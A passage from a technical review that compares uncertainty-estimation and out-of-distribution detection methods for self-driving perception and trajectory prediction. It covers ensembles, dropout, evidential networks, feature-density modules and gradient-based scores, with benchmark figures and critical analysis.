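The same review then tested the detectors on KITTI without retraining them. The plain detector reached an mAP of 37.1% for cars and people, the single-pass version with variance 39.2%, and the ensembles 39.5%. Most of the accuracy gain on unfamiliar data therefore came from training the network to predict its variance, which needs no repeated passes. On a third dataset, from the ride-hailing company Lyft, every method scored about 5% to 6%.

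The CenterNet results are harder to reconcile. Both papers trained detectors on KITTI and tested them on other cities' data. For cars in BDD100K, the ensemble in *CertainNet* had a lower average precision than a single CenterNet (26.8% against 34.5%), while the ensemble in *EvCenterNet* had a higher one (30.0% against 27.6%). The likely cause is the way boxes are merged. Five models may draw five different boxes around one car, and a rule has to decide which boxes belong together. *CertainNet* attributes its ensemble's poor result to this rule, which was tuned on KITTI. On nuImages, an extension of nuScenes, its ensemble detected 3,229 cars and the single model 3,714, which is consistent with the rule discarding boxes on which the models disagreed. An ensemble of detectors can therefore miss objects in unfamiliar scenes, which is where engineers would want to use it.

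In both papers, the single-pass method was the most accurate on unfamiliar data, but each was the method its paper proposed. Such a method needs less computation in the car but takes more work to develop. EvCenterNet needs several additional terms in its training objective, and in one comparison its precision on KITTI cars dropped from 87.3% to 76.4% without the weighting that corrects for how few pixels contain the centre of an object. A single-pass method also cannot monitor an existing detector without retraining it.

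### Restricting dropout to a few layers

To reduce the time repeated passes take, Azevedo and colleagues inserted dropout only near the end of YOLOv3, just before the last layers of its three output heads, and saved the features from everything before that. Ten runs of the last layers took two to three times as long as one run of the whole network, compared with ten times as long for ten full runs.

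Whether that is fast enough depends on the computer. The plain detector took 12 ms on an RTX 2080, a desktop graphics card that drew 216 watts, so with ten partial runs it would take roughly 24 to 36 ms. On a Jetson TX2, a small embedded computer that drew 9 watts, the plain detector already took 162 ms, and ten partial runs raise this to roughly 320 to 490 ms. Power use rose only slightly on both devices, but each image takes two to three times as long, so the energy per image also rises two to three times.

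On a general collection of photographs, the partial version more than doubled YOLOv3's score on the quality measure used in the RetinaNet test, from 9.3% to 20.3%. Five complete models scored slightly lower, at 19.5%. The comparison with plain YOLOv3 overstates the gain from both methods, because the measure penalizes plain YOLOv3 for giving no uncertainty for the position of its boxes. Accuracy also fell, from 26.1% to 22.7% mAP. Engineers can add this kind of dropout to a trained detector without retraining it, which makes it one of the few low-computation options for an existing model, but they need access to the detector's internal layers.

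Kamath and colleagues tested how much the early layers matter for OOD detection. They used a variant of dropout that switches off individual connections instead of whole units. Their 20-layer network had learned to classify small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the OOD images showed house numbers. With 25 runs of the entire network, the AUROC was 88.3%. When they kept the first 16 layers fixed and repeated only the last four, it was 89.6%. If all layers took equally long, the formula above would give a 77% saving in computing time, because the computer would run 116 layers instead of 500.

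Kamath and colleagues are rightly cautious about this saving. They expected a larger loss and suggest that its absence may mean the method does not measure epistemic uncertainty well. Fixed early layers also have a weakness that tests on house numbers may not expose. If those layers turn an unfamiliar object into features that resemble a familiar one, every repeated run starts from the same misleading features, and the runs may well agree.

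### Early warnings in a driving simulator

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) comes closer to measuring whether a warning would arrive in time to prevent an accident, which accuracy scores and frame rates don't show. It uses a simulator from the online school Udacity, in which a car drives round a closed track at a constant 30 miles per hour. A small neural network called DAVE-2 computes a steering angle from the camera image. The car fails when it leaves the track.

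The test drives contained 265 such failures, in three groups. In the extreme group, a network trained in sunshine drove in darkness, heavy weather or both. The moderate group had milder rain, fog or snow. In the third group, the weather was sunny, but the steering network was faulty because the researchers had deliberately spoiled its training.

The monitor runs several steering networks, or one network several times with dropout, and uses the variance of the steering angles as its uncertainty score. It takes the highest score in each second. To set the alarm threshold, Grewal and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to the scores from normal sunny drives and chose a value that ordinary scores should rarely exceed. They checked whether an alarm went off one, two or three seconds before each failure. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 40 metres in three seconds, which earlier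 research in the same simulator had found sufficient to avoid a failure.

They tried ensembles of 2 to 120 models and dropout with 2 to 128 runs, and compared both with two existing monitors. SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It was trained only on images of sunny drives, so it tends to reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, and a large error triggers the alarm. ThirdEye derives its score from an attention map, which marks the parts of the image that most influenced the steering.

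The table shows averages over the three groups and the three warning times. Recall is the share of failures with a warning, and precision is the share of warnings that were correct.

| Monitor | Recall | Precision | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, 5 models | 94% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble, 10 models | 96% | 79% | under 5 ms |
| Ensemble, 50 models | 94% | 96% | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 92% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
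| Dropout, 128 runs | 88% | 36% | 46.9 ms |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% | over 100 times the ensembles' |

An ensemble of five models was faster than dropout and predicted failures better, and dropout did not improve beyond 32 forward passes. The ensemble ran on an ordinary desktop processor, without using the graphics card. Each steering network takes up only 4.7 megabytes, and even the 50-model ensemble needed just 1.4 gigabytes of working memory, compared with 27.6 for SelfOracle and 7.3 for ThirdEye. These results are the best evidence against the claim that ensembles are too computationally demanding to run in real time.

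The warnings were less reliable than the averages suggest. The paper's abstract says that ensembles caught most failures "without any false alarms". For five models this is true of the faulty networks, but in extreme weather only 42% of the alarms were correct. The researchers' main score, called F3, hides much of the difference because it gives recall far more weight than precision:

$$F_3=\frac{10\,P\,R}{9\,P+R}$$

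The recall-weighted score is still almost 90% with a precision P of 0.42 and a recall R of 1. Emphasizing recall makes sense because a missed failure may be a crash, but a car that brakes for no reason can also cause one.

Grewal and colleagues set the ensembles' threshold so that one in a thousand scores from normal driving should exceed it. With one score per second, that is a false alarm about every 17 minutes. For dropout and SelfOracle, they set the thresholds at one in a hundred, or a false alarm every 100 seconds. These rates are targets from the fitted distribution, and the paper reports no measured rate to compare them with. They also describe the false alarm count inconsistently, writing in one passage that they used normal drives and in another that the precision figures refer to abnormal conditions.

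In moderate weather, five models warned of every failure one second ahead but of only 70% three seconds ahead. In extreme weather, they predicted every failure at all three warning times, probably because conditions were abnormal from the start of the drive and the score was high long before the car left the track.

SelfOracle, which relies only on OOD detection, detected 95% of failures in extreme weather with a precision of 72%. Its F3 score there was 92%, compared with 87% for ensembles of five or ten models. In sunshine, it detected only 57% of the failures caused by a faulty network, while the five-model ensemble detected 92%. SelfOracle's autoencoder uses only the image, and images of a sunny track resemble its training data however badly the network steers.

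When the ensemble succeeded with faulty networks, it appears to have been scoring images from drives that another network had steered. Grewal and colleagues reused recorded drives from earlier research and trained new, reliable steering networks for their ensembles. The ensemble may therefore have reacted to the view from a car that was already drifting out of its lane. Such a warning is still useful, but it does not show that an ensemble can recognise a fault that all its members share.

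### From a steering network to a full driving stack

The ensembles in the simulator ran quickly because DAVE-2 is a small network. Going from five models to 50 added about 15 ms, or a third of a millisecond per model. Five copies of CenterNet took 243 ms on a graphics card, roughly a hundred times as long as five copies of DAVE-2 on a desktop processor. The DAVE-2 results show that five passes can be fast enough to use, but they are little evidence that five passes of a large perception network would be.

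The steering network's output is also simple: a single angle. Averaging five angles and computing their variance takes negligible time. Five object detectors each produce a list of boxes, and the software must work out which boxes describe the same car before it can compare them. The CenterNet tests suggest that errors in this matching can eliminate the ensemble's gain in accuracy.

In a modular system, engineers must also decide what to do with several outputs from one module. With five perception networks and five trajectory predictors, there are five predictions if each predictor uses the output of one perception network, but 25 if each predictor processes all five lists of objects. Perception can avoid this increase by merging its outputs into a single list, but the predictors then lose information about where the perception networks disagreed, unless the list includes uncertainty estimates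 that they can use.

The ability to detect problems may not carry over either, because the simulator study had two advantages over tests on the *Shifts* data. The simulated track has no traffic, so no other driver's intentions are unclear, and night or heavy snow changes almost the entire image. On the *Shifts* data, where other drivers often had several plausible paths, five models separated ID from OOD scenes no better than chance. The labels also differ, since Grewal and colleagues predicted actual failures instead of a change of city.

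Grewal and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to other driving systems or simulators, and they left modular systems for later work. They also counted alarms without letting the car respond to them, so they did not test whether responding would have kept the car on the track.

Later research on failure prediction has used more realistic systems, sometimes for a different purpose. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) tests end-to-end and modular systems in the CARLA simulator to help engineers find weaknesses before a car goes on the road. Its tool, Foresee, computes where the car could be in the near future, looks for near misses and then varies the scenario around them to provoke a failure. Foresee found 38% more failures than an existing failure predictor and was 1.42 times as fast. The speed-up refers to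 the search for failures in simulation, so it does not show how much computation an on-board monitor would need.

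## A trajectory predictor with separate modules for OOD scenes and expected error

Wiederer and colleagues monitor a single trained trajectory predictor by attaching two small modules to it. One scores how unfamiliar the scene is, and the other estimates how large the forecast's error will be. Both use features that the predictor has already computed, so each forecast still takes one forward pass.

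### How the two modules work

The predictor is adapted from HiVT, a network that takes a list of positions and map lines as input instead of an image. For each road user, the encoder takes in the recent motion of all road users within 50 metres and the nearby lanes, with their speed limits, priority and traffic lights. It condenses these inputs into 128 features. The decoder turns the features into five candidate paths, each with a probability and a spread around every predicted position.

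Engineers first train the encoder and decoder as they would without a monitor, so that the network assigns a high likelihood to the path each road user actually took. They then freeze the predictor's weights and fit the two modules to its features, which leaves the forecasts unchanged. In *Self-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Shao, Li and Wang (2023) tried training a similar error-predicting module together with its predictor. The module ranked errors about as well as when trained separately, but the forecasts got worse.

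The OOD module computes a density score, which is the negative log-likelihood of the feature vector h under a six-component Gaussian mixture model. The paper lists 99,078 parameters for this module, which matches six full 128 by 128 covariance matrices plus the centres and weights. Full matrices let the score rise for an unusual combination of features even if each feature is ordinary by itself.

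The uncertainty module is a three-layer network g, which learns to predict the logarithm of the weighted ADE from the same features:

$$\hat{e}(h)=g(h),\qquad \text{trained to minimize}\quad\left(\log \text{wADE}-\hat{e}(h)\right)^2$$

Because of the logarithm, the penalty depends on the ratio of predicted to actual error, so predicting 1 metre when the error is 0.5 is penalised as much as predicting 10 when it is 5. Weighted ADE is easier to predict than minimum ADE, which depends on how close the best of the five paths happens to come to the true one. At a T-junction, weighted ADE is high whichever way the car turns, so the network can learn to predict a large error there.

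A toy example with two features instead of 128 shows how the scores can differ. Suppose the mixture has two equal components, centred on (0, 0) and (4, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. Suppose also that the error network has learned ê = −1.2 + 0.5h₁, where h₁ is the first feature.

| Scene | Features | OOD score | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its lane | (0, 0) | 2.5 | 0.3 m |
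| Car waits at a T-junction | (4, 0) | 2.5 | 2.2 m |
| Pickup hangs at an angle behind a tow truck | (0, 4) | 10.5 | 0.3 m |

The mixture gives the lane and the junction the same score because both are common in training, so only the error network distinguishes them. The error network predicts the same small error for the towed pickup as for the car in its lane, because its rule doesn't use the second feature. The separate OOD score guards against such cases.

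### Five scores on the same predictor

Wiederer and colleagues compared their modules with three other scores on the *Shifts* test set, using the same predictor for all of them. A random ranking of the forecasts gives an R-AUC of 0.536, and a perfect ranking gives 0.190.

| Score | AUROC | R-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in the paths, as in *Shifts* | 54.6% | 0.440 |
| Spread of the predictor's own output | 50.3% | 0.244 |
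| Variance of a Gaussian process on the features | 52.6% | 0.265 |
| Error network | 52.3% | 0.232 |
| Gaussian mixture | 56.8% | 0.440 |

No score was best at both detecting OOD scenes and predicting error. The error network's ranking is 88% of the way from random to perfect, but its AUROC is close to chance. The mixture has the highest AUROC, but its ranking is only 28% of the way to perfect. Wiederer and colleagues conclude that a system should not use one method for both tasks, and these figures support that conclusion, at least for the five scores they tried.

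It is less clear that the OOD score helps the system catch bad forecasts. The error network, trained on dry Moscow streets, ranks errors almost as well in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, with an R-AUC of 21.5% of the average error on ID scenes and 22.0% on OOD scenes. Its ranking should be much worse on OOD scenes if it failed there the way it fails on the towed pickup in the toy example. The paper illustrates two OOD scenes in which the forecast is poor and the mixture's score is high, but it does not count the bad forecasts that the mixture flags and the error network misses. That count is needed to justify running both.

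Error networks do not always hold up this well. Shao and colleagues trained theirs on drone recordings of an intersection in China and then tested it on an intersection in Bulgaria. The share of the distance between random and perfect that it covered fell from 92% to 76%. An ensemble of five models fell by about as much, from 89% to 74%, so the weakness is not specific to error networks. (These shares are not directly comparable with the 88% on *Shifts*, because Shao and colleagues discard uncertain forecasts instead of replacing them with the truth.)

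### The headline gains

The abstract reports improvements over earlier work of 2.8% for OOD detection and 10.1% for uncertainty estimation. Both figures are correct but overstate what the modules contribute.

The 2.8% is the percentage-point difference between the mixture's AUROC of 56.8% and the 54.0% achieved by an earlier *Shifts* leaderboard entry that used a different predictor. On the same predictor, the best other score reached an AUROC of 54.6%, so the mixture's advantage is 2.2 points.

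The 10.1% improvement is the drop in R-AUC from 0.258, for the ensemble of five behavioural-cloning models, to 0.232, for the new predictor with the error network. The best other score on the new predictor was 0.244, so the error network improved on it by about 5%. More than half of the 10.1% improvement was therefore available from the new predictor's own output, without an added module.

The new predictor achieved this with almost the same average error as the ensemble, a weighted ADE of 1.072 metres against 1.082. But the closest of its five paths is off by only 0.410 metres on average, about half the ensemble's 0.824. It also outputs a spread for each path, which is a better guide to its errors than the ensemble's average confidence was to the ensemble's.

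The mixture's performance also depends on how the predictor is trained, because a detector added after training can only use the differences between scenes that the encoder has kept. For a *Shifts* competition metric, Wiederer and colleagues trained another version of the predictor with its spread fixed at one. The mixture reached an AUROC of 59.3% on that version's features, 2.5 points higher than on the original's. That gain is slightly larger than the mixture's lead over its best rival.

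Wiederer and colleagues used some OOD data to choose the number of mixture components. They fit the mixture only to ID features, but they tried eight sizes between 1 and 16 and kept six components because that gave the highest AUROC on the development set, which contains OOD scenes. The effect is probably small, since there were few options and the development set's OOD scenes come from different places than those in the test set. An engineer with no OOD examples would have to choose the size in some other way.

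### Why 56.8% is a weak result

An AUROC of 56.8% is not far above guessing, and an alarm based on such a score would be of little use. Suppose the scores of ID and OOD scenes each follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is then

$$d=\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.568)\approx 0.24$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With so much overlap, a threshold that flags 5% of ID scenes catches only 8% of OOD scenes. On the *Shifts* test set that would be about 800 correct alarms and 1,340 false ones. A threshold low enough to catch 90% of OOD scenes would flag 85% of ID scenes as well. The real scores need not be normal, but any detector with this AUROC faces a similar trade-off.

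Part of the reason may be that the labels are hard to infer from the predictor's input. HiVT describes positions relative to one another, so its input doesn't include the scene's location. It also receives no camera images, so snow can affect its input only by changing how people drive. A straight street in Ann Arbor may therefore produce nearly the same features as one in Moscow.

The encoder may also have discarded differences that matter. It was trained only to forecast Moscow traffic, so its 128 features may omit details that are important in Tel Aviv but never helped in Moscow. City-based labels are not enough to determine how much each explanation contributes.

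### What the check costs

The mixture takes 0.05 ms on a desktop processor, and the error network takes 0.09 ms on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. If they run one after the other, they add 0.14 ms, which Wiederer and colleagues give as about 5% of the predictor's running time. The predictor therefore takes roughly 2.8 ms, of which the decoder takes 0.8 ms. Since both modules need only the encoder's features, they could in principle run alongside the decoder and finish before it, adding almost no time.

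The 400% overhead for an ensemble of five is calculated, because Wiederer and colleagues did not build or time an ensemble of their predictor. Based on their figures, the ensemble would take about 14 ms, or 7% of the 200 ms between updates from Yandex's perception system. So for a predictor this fast, training and memory requirements are stronger reasons to reject an ensemble than running time.

Shao and colleagues measured the difference on an RTX 2080 Super with a smaller predictor. One predictor with its error module took 10.7 ms per frame, while an ensemble of five models took 36.8 ms, about 3.4 times as long. Five dropout runs took almost the same time as the ensemble. The error module also ranked errors slightly better than the ensemble. However, it increased the number of parameters by 24%, because it processes the scene over time and estimates an error for each future step.

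### What the modules need from a predictor

Wiederer and colleagues call their approach model-agnostic because the modules can work with any encoder that outputs a feature vector for each road user. Their code can run the second training stage alone on an existing predictor, without changing the predictor's weights. However, engineers need access to the predictor's internal features, as well as recorded scenes with known outcomes, to fit the modules. A carmaker that buys a closed predictor and receives only the forecast paths could not use this method. Engineers would also have to refit both modules after every encoder update, because the same scene would then produce different features.

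Wiederer and colleagues tested the mixture only on their two versions of HiVT. Error regression has somewhat broader support, because an earlier entry on the *Shifts* leaderboard used it with a transformer that processes the scene as an image. That entry's R-AUC was 25% of its average error, compared with 22% for HiVT and 50% for a random ranking.

Giving the error network the forecast path as an input may also improve it with little extra computation. Wiederer and colleagues' network uses the scene's features but not the forecast whose error it predicts. When Shao and colleagues added the forecast path to their module's inputs, the share of the distance to a perfect ranking that it covered rose from 90% to 92%.

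### Evidential predictors

Evidential learning also needs just one forward pass, but it builds the uncertainty estimate into the predictor. In *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction*, Marvi, Rist and colleagues (2025) combine the HiVT encoder with a new decoder. For each coordinate of each predicted position, the decoder outputs the coordinate's value, v, α and β, the same kind of numbers that the object detector EvCenterNet outputs. The epistemic variance is the square of EvCenterNet's uncertainty. The method also computes an aleatoric variance, β/(α − 1), but it does not estimate the two variances independently, because the epistemic variance is always the aleatoric variance divided by v. Mohammed, Daneshfar and Lió warn more generally in *GEM-FI* that evidential models can remain overconfident.

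The decoder also outputs an amount of evidence for each of the K candidate paths. Marvi and colleagues add the aleatoric and epistemic variances, average them over time and over the paths, and multiply the result by K/S, where S is the total evidence. This yields one score per road user that no longer separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

Unlike the modules of Wiederer and colleagues, this method requires retraining because the new outputs need their own training objective. Marvi and colleagues trained the whole predictor for up to 70 passes through the data on eight graphics cards. They tested it on Argoverse 1 and 2, two public collections of recorded drives, and compared it with an error network like the one described above.

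| Method | Weighted ADE, Argoverse 2 | R-AUC, Argoverse 2 | Weighted ADE, Argoverse 1 | R-AUC, Argoverse 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain HiVT | 2.91 m | 1.13 | 1.85 m | 0.74 |
| HiVT with error network | 2.91 m | 1.09 | 1.85 m | 0.70 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.44 m | 1.30 | 2.17 m | 0.83 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.20 m | 1.19 | 2.09 m | 0.78 |
| Evidential positions | 2.87 m | 1.09 | 1.88 m | 0.74 |
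| Evidential positions and path probabilities | 2.98 m | 1.16 | 1.94 m | 0.75 |

The error network matched the better evidential version on Argoverse 2 and beat both versions on Argoverse 1. Retraining did pay off in accuracy: on Argoverse 2, the error of the closest path fell from 1.06 to 0.83 metres. Engineers who already have a predictor they are happy with would gain little in R-AUC from replacing it with an evidential one. (Julian Schmidt is an author of both papers, so this is not a fully independent test of the error network.)

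The ensemble looks poor in this table mainly because its forecasts have a larger weighted ADE. Its R-AUC divided by its weighted ADE is about 37% on both datasets, the lowest of any method. The others lie between 37% and 40%, so all six rank their own errors about equally well. Marvi and colleagues used clustering to merge the 30 candidate paths per road user that the ensemble and dropout produced, which may have made the weighted ADE worse.

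Marvi and colleagues report that an evidential forecast takes 5.6 ms, almost nine times faster than the methods that need several passes. They did not test whether its uncertainty estimates detect OOD scenes.

In the paper's examples, evidential uncertainty was highest in situations that depended on someone's decision, such as whether a vehicle would yield to a pedestrian. The largest errors were mostly for fast vehicles going straight, because a small misjudgement of speed adds up to many metres over the forecast. A network that predicts error in metres can therefore score well on R-AUC partly by learning that fast vehicles have large errors, but a warning about the pedestrian may be more useful to a planner.

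Marvi and colleagues also used the uncertainty to choose training data. They trained the predictor on half of Argoverse 2, added the most uncertain half of the remaining scenes and continued training. The weighted ADE was 2.77 metres, compared with 2.92 when they added random scenes and 2.87 for the predictor trained on everything. The comparison with random scenes is more informative because the model trained on everything followed a different schedule. Choosing data this way makes the forecasts themselves more accurate, which the modules in Wiederer and colleagues cannot do because the predictor's weights stay frozen.

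An earlier evidential predictor did face an OOD test. Itkina and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Interpretable Self-Aware Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, split the scene into three parts: the vehicle's own past motion, the road layout and the surrounding traffic. For each part, the network learns how common such features are among the training scenes that led to each of 64 possible paths. For path c, the evidence is

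$$\alpha_c=1+N_c\,r(z\mid c)$$

where N is the number of training scenes in which the vehicle took that path and r is the density of the features z among them. In a familiar scene the density is high and the evidence adds up to a large number. In a completely unfamiliar one the density is close to zero, and the total falls towards 64, one for each path. The network averages the evidence from the three parts, and engineers can look at each part separately to find out whether the road or the driving was unusual.

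Itkina and Kochenderfer tested this on nuScenes with two artificial distribution shifts. In the first, they trained on slow vehicles and used fast vehicles as OOD data. In the second, they trained on Singapore scenes without roundabouts or big streets and used Boston scenes with roundabouts as OOD data.

| Shift | Evidential predictor | Ensemble, 5 models | Ensemble, 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|
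| Slow to fast vehicles | 95.5% | 69.3% | 91.3% |
| Singapore to Boston roundabouts | 83.8% | 55.2% | 55.3% |

These AUROCs are far above the 56.8% on *Shifts*, but these shifts are much easier to recognise. In the speed test, a vehicle counts as OOD if it covered at least 10 metres during the observed second. The predictor receives that motion as input, so a rule that checks the distance would reach 100%. The Boston test is more convincing, although traffic there also drives on the other side of the road.

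On ID scenes, the evidential network was somewhat less accurate than the plain predictor it was based on. The ADE of its most likely path was 9% higher in the speed test and 2% higher in the Boston test. Itkina and Kochenderfer add that the density-estimation networks can be brittle and slow to train, and work poorly with many features. Their model uses only four features for each part of the scene, while the Gaussian mixture in Wiederer and colleagues uses all 128 features of an existing encoder.

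## A gradient-based detector tested on the same driving data

The Gaussian mixture that Wiederer and colleagues fitted to their predictor's features reached an AUROC of only 56.8% on *Shifts*. In April 2026, De Vita and colleagues reported 71.0% on the same dataset in *Forecasting the Past*. Their post-hoc monitor makes an extra forecast whose outcome is already known, and scores the scene by how sensitive that forecast's error is to the network's internal features.

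### Forecasting motion that has already happened

A car cannot compute a real forecast's error in time to use it, because the true path lies in the future. De Vita and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting each road user's observed track, which lasts five seconds in *Shifts*, in two. An added decoder forecasts roughly the second half from the first, and the software can immediately compare the result with the recorded positions.

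To build the monitor, engineers freeze the trained predictor's encoder and train a new decoder with the same architecture as the original decoder. The training requires only observed tracks and doesn't change the predictor's forecasts. The method requires access to the encoder, which presumably has to process the first half of the track separately, because features computed from the whole track would reveal the second half.

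The pickup hanging at an angle behind a tow truck shows why this might work. A decoder trained on ordinary traffic may well predict that the pickup moves in the direction it points, but the last few seconds of its track show that it did not. Because the monitor relies on observed motion, it cannot flag a strange manoeuvre before it starts, and it has little data on a vehicle that has just come into view.

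The OOD score is the length of the gradient of this forecast's loss:

$$S=\left\lVert \nabla_{h_L}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{past}}\right\rVert_2$$

Here L is the loss on the second half of the track, and h is the list of numbers entering the decoder's last layer. The gradient gives the rate at which L changes with each of those numbers. Unlike in training, the network's weights stay fixed, and the software records only the gradient's length.

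### How equal losses can give unequal gradients

Suppose the last layer converts a single number h into two positions along the road, and raising h by 1 moves both forward by 1 metre. In one scene the forecast is 1 metre too far ahead at both steps, and in another it is 1 metre too far ahead at the first step and 1 metre too far behind at the second. The mean squared error is 1 in both scenes. Its gradient with respect to h is 2 in the first scene, because lowering h would correct both positions, and 0 in the second, because a small change in h would reduce one error and increase the other. A consistent error like the first could come from a driver who brakes harder than the decoder predicts, while alternating errors look more like sensor noise.

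The gradient can also differ from the loss if the decoder predicts a spread σ around each position, as many trajectory predictors do. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, give the loss for a normal distribution and its gradient with respect to the predicted position μ. For a single forecast with error e, and leaving out a constant, they are

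$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2+\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2},\qquad \left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\mu}\right|=\frac{|e|}{\sigma^2}$$

Two invented cases have almost the same loss:

| Forecast of the second half | Spread σ | Error e | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with a typical error | 1.0 m | 1.00 m | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Confident, with twice the expected error | 0.2 m | 0.41 m | 0.49 | 10.3 |

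Missing by two standard deviations raises the second forecast's loss, but its narrow spread lowers it by nearly as much. Its gradient is still ten times as large as the first forecast's. The last layer's weights then determine how much of this difference reaches h. A gradient score of this kind is therefore highest when the decoder predicts a narrow spread but is wrong.

### Results on Shifts

The AUROC of 71.0% is 14 points above the mixture's and at least 18 points above those of the ensembles that Malinin and colleagues tested. Vehicle tracks evidently contain enough information about the city or the weather to reach this AUROC, which helps to explain the mixture's weak result. Unlike the mixture, the gradient score compares a forecast with the recorded positions themselves, so it can pick up differences that the encoder has discarded.

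De Vita and colleagues compared their decoder with two other networks trained without labels. An autoencoder reconstructs the whole observed track, and a masked autoencoder fills in a random half of the track's time steps. The table shows the AUROC on *Shifts* for gradients taken at different places in each network, and for the loss alone.

| Network | Gradient at last layer | Gradient at encoder's features | Gradient of all parameters | Loss alone |
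|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 50.6% | 56.3% | 57.3% | 50.0% |
| Masked autoencoder | 50.5% | 56.1% | 57.5% | 49.0% |
| Forecasting the past | 71.3% | 60.2% | 58.7% | 51.0% |

Neither the forecasting task nor the last-layer gradient is enough by itself. The forecasting decoder's loss performs close to chance, and so does the last-layer gradient of both autoencoders. The autoencoders may be weak partly because they reconstruct OOD inputs too well. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) warn in *OOD-RL-Bench* that autoencoders can sometimes do this. Filling random gaps is also easier than forecasting, since a network can interpolate between the positions on either side of a gap.

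It is less clear why using all parameters is so much worse than using the last layer. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, found that gradient size differs by orders of magnitude between the layers of image-generating networks, so a single gradient length computed over all layers mostly reflects the few with the largest gradients. The same could be happening here. The choice of layer makes a difference of over 12 points, and an engineer with no OOD examples could not check whether the last layer is also the best choice for a different predictor.

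Research on image classifiers gives some reason to doubt that the gradient itself is essential, although *GROOD* (2023) argues that gradients separate ID from OOD images better than features or outputs do. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) showed that some popular gradient scores equal the size of the last layer's input multiplied by a measure of how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities. In its small-scale tests, two scores that used only the probabilities averaged 93.3% and 93.5%, while the best gradient score averaged 92.6%. An equivalent test for trajectories would compare the gradient with the error divided by the predicted variance, which needs no gradient calculation. The ablation above compares the gradient only with the loss.

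An AUROC of 71.0% is still low for an alarm. If the scores are normally distributed, as assumed for the mixture, a threshold that flags 5% of ID scenes catches 19% of OOD scenes, compared with the mixture's 8%. To catch 90% of OOD scenes, the detector would have to flag 69% of ID scenes, compared with 85% for the mixture.

### Missing manoeuvres and reversed gradients

In a second test, De Vita and colleagues removed one kind of motion from the Argoverse training data and treated it as OOD. They did this for right turns, left turns and vehicles whose top speed exceeded the training data's median speed. The baselines were three standard anomaly detectors: a kernel density estimate, a one-class support vector machine and an isolation forest, which scores a case by how few random splits separate it from the rest.

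| Motion removed from training | Best of three baselines | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|
| Right turns | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| Left turns | 55.2% | 70.3% |
| High speed | 70.8% | 79.2% |

The gradient score performed best in all three cases. The speed result is less impressive than it looks, because a simple speed check should do far better both here and in Itkina and Kochenderfer's speed test.

De Vita and colleagues also report a serious weakness. OOD scenes produced larger gradients than ID scenes on *Shifts*, as expected, but often produced smaller ones on Argoverse, where the results also varied noticeably between runs. If most OOD gradients are smaller, the score can only reach an AUROC above 70% by treating small gradients as a sign of OOD data, the opposite of the rule that works on *Shifts*.

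They suggest that training failed to converge, because removing so many trajectories left the loss high at the end. This is plausible, since Dauncey and colleagues expect small gradients on familiar data only if the network has reached a minimum of its loss. Failed convergence explains why familiar scenes might have large gradients, but not why unfamiliar scenes should have smaller ones.

The formula from Seitzer and colleagues offers another possible explanation. When the predicted spread matches the typical error, the gradient is roughly 1 divided by the error, so forecasts that fit well get larger gradients. For example, a familiar vehicle with a spread and an error of 0.1 metres has a gradient of 10, while an unfamiliar one with 2 metres for both has a gradient of 0.5. If this happened on Argoverse, whether unfamiliar vehicles get larger or smaller gradients depends on whether the decoder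 still predicts a small spread when its error is large, and longer training would not necessarily fix the problem.

In image classifiers, the target used to compute the loss can determine whether ID or OOD images have larger gradients. Lee, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*, treat a large gradient as evidence that an image is OOD, because the network would have to change a lot to represent it. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, found on ImageNet that ID images had larger gradients than OOD images when they computed the loss against equal probabilities for all classes, but smaller gradients when they computed it against the class that the network had predicted. Forecasting the past uses the recorded positions as its target, so ID scenes should have smaller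 gradients, but this did not always hold on Argoverse.

### Setting a threshold in advance

Engineers must set the threshold for a car's monitor before they know which shifts will occur. They usually take ID scores and flag anything above a high percentile, such as the 95th. Assuming normally distributed scores and the 79.2% from the speed test, this threshold would flag 31% of OOD cases if their gradients were larger than usual. If their gradients were smaller by the same amount, it would flag 0.3% of them, compared with the 5% of ID cases it flags by mistake.

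A threshold at each end would be safer because engineers wouldn't have to know beforehand which way OOD cases move the gradients. Dauncey and colleagues describe an older score for image-generating models that treats a likelihood as suspicious if it is much lower or much higher than average. Flagging the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of gradients would catch 21% of the OOD cases in this example, whichever way they moved, which is about a third fewer than with the correct one-sided threshold.

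They could also try to test the direction by holding back a manoeuvre from training, but holding one back may have caused the reversal on Argoverse. Results there also varied between runs, so they would have to repeat the test whenever they retrained the monitor.

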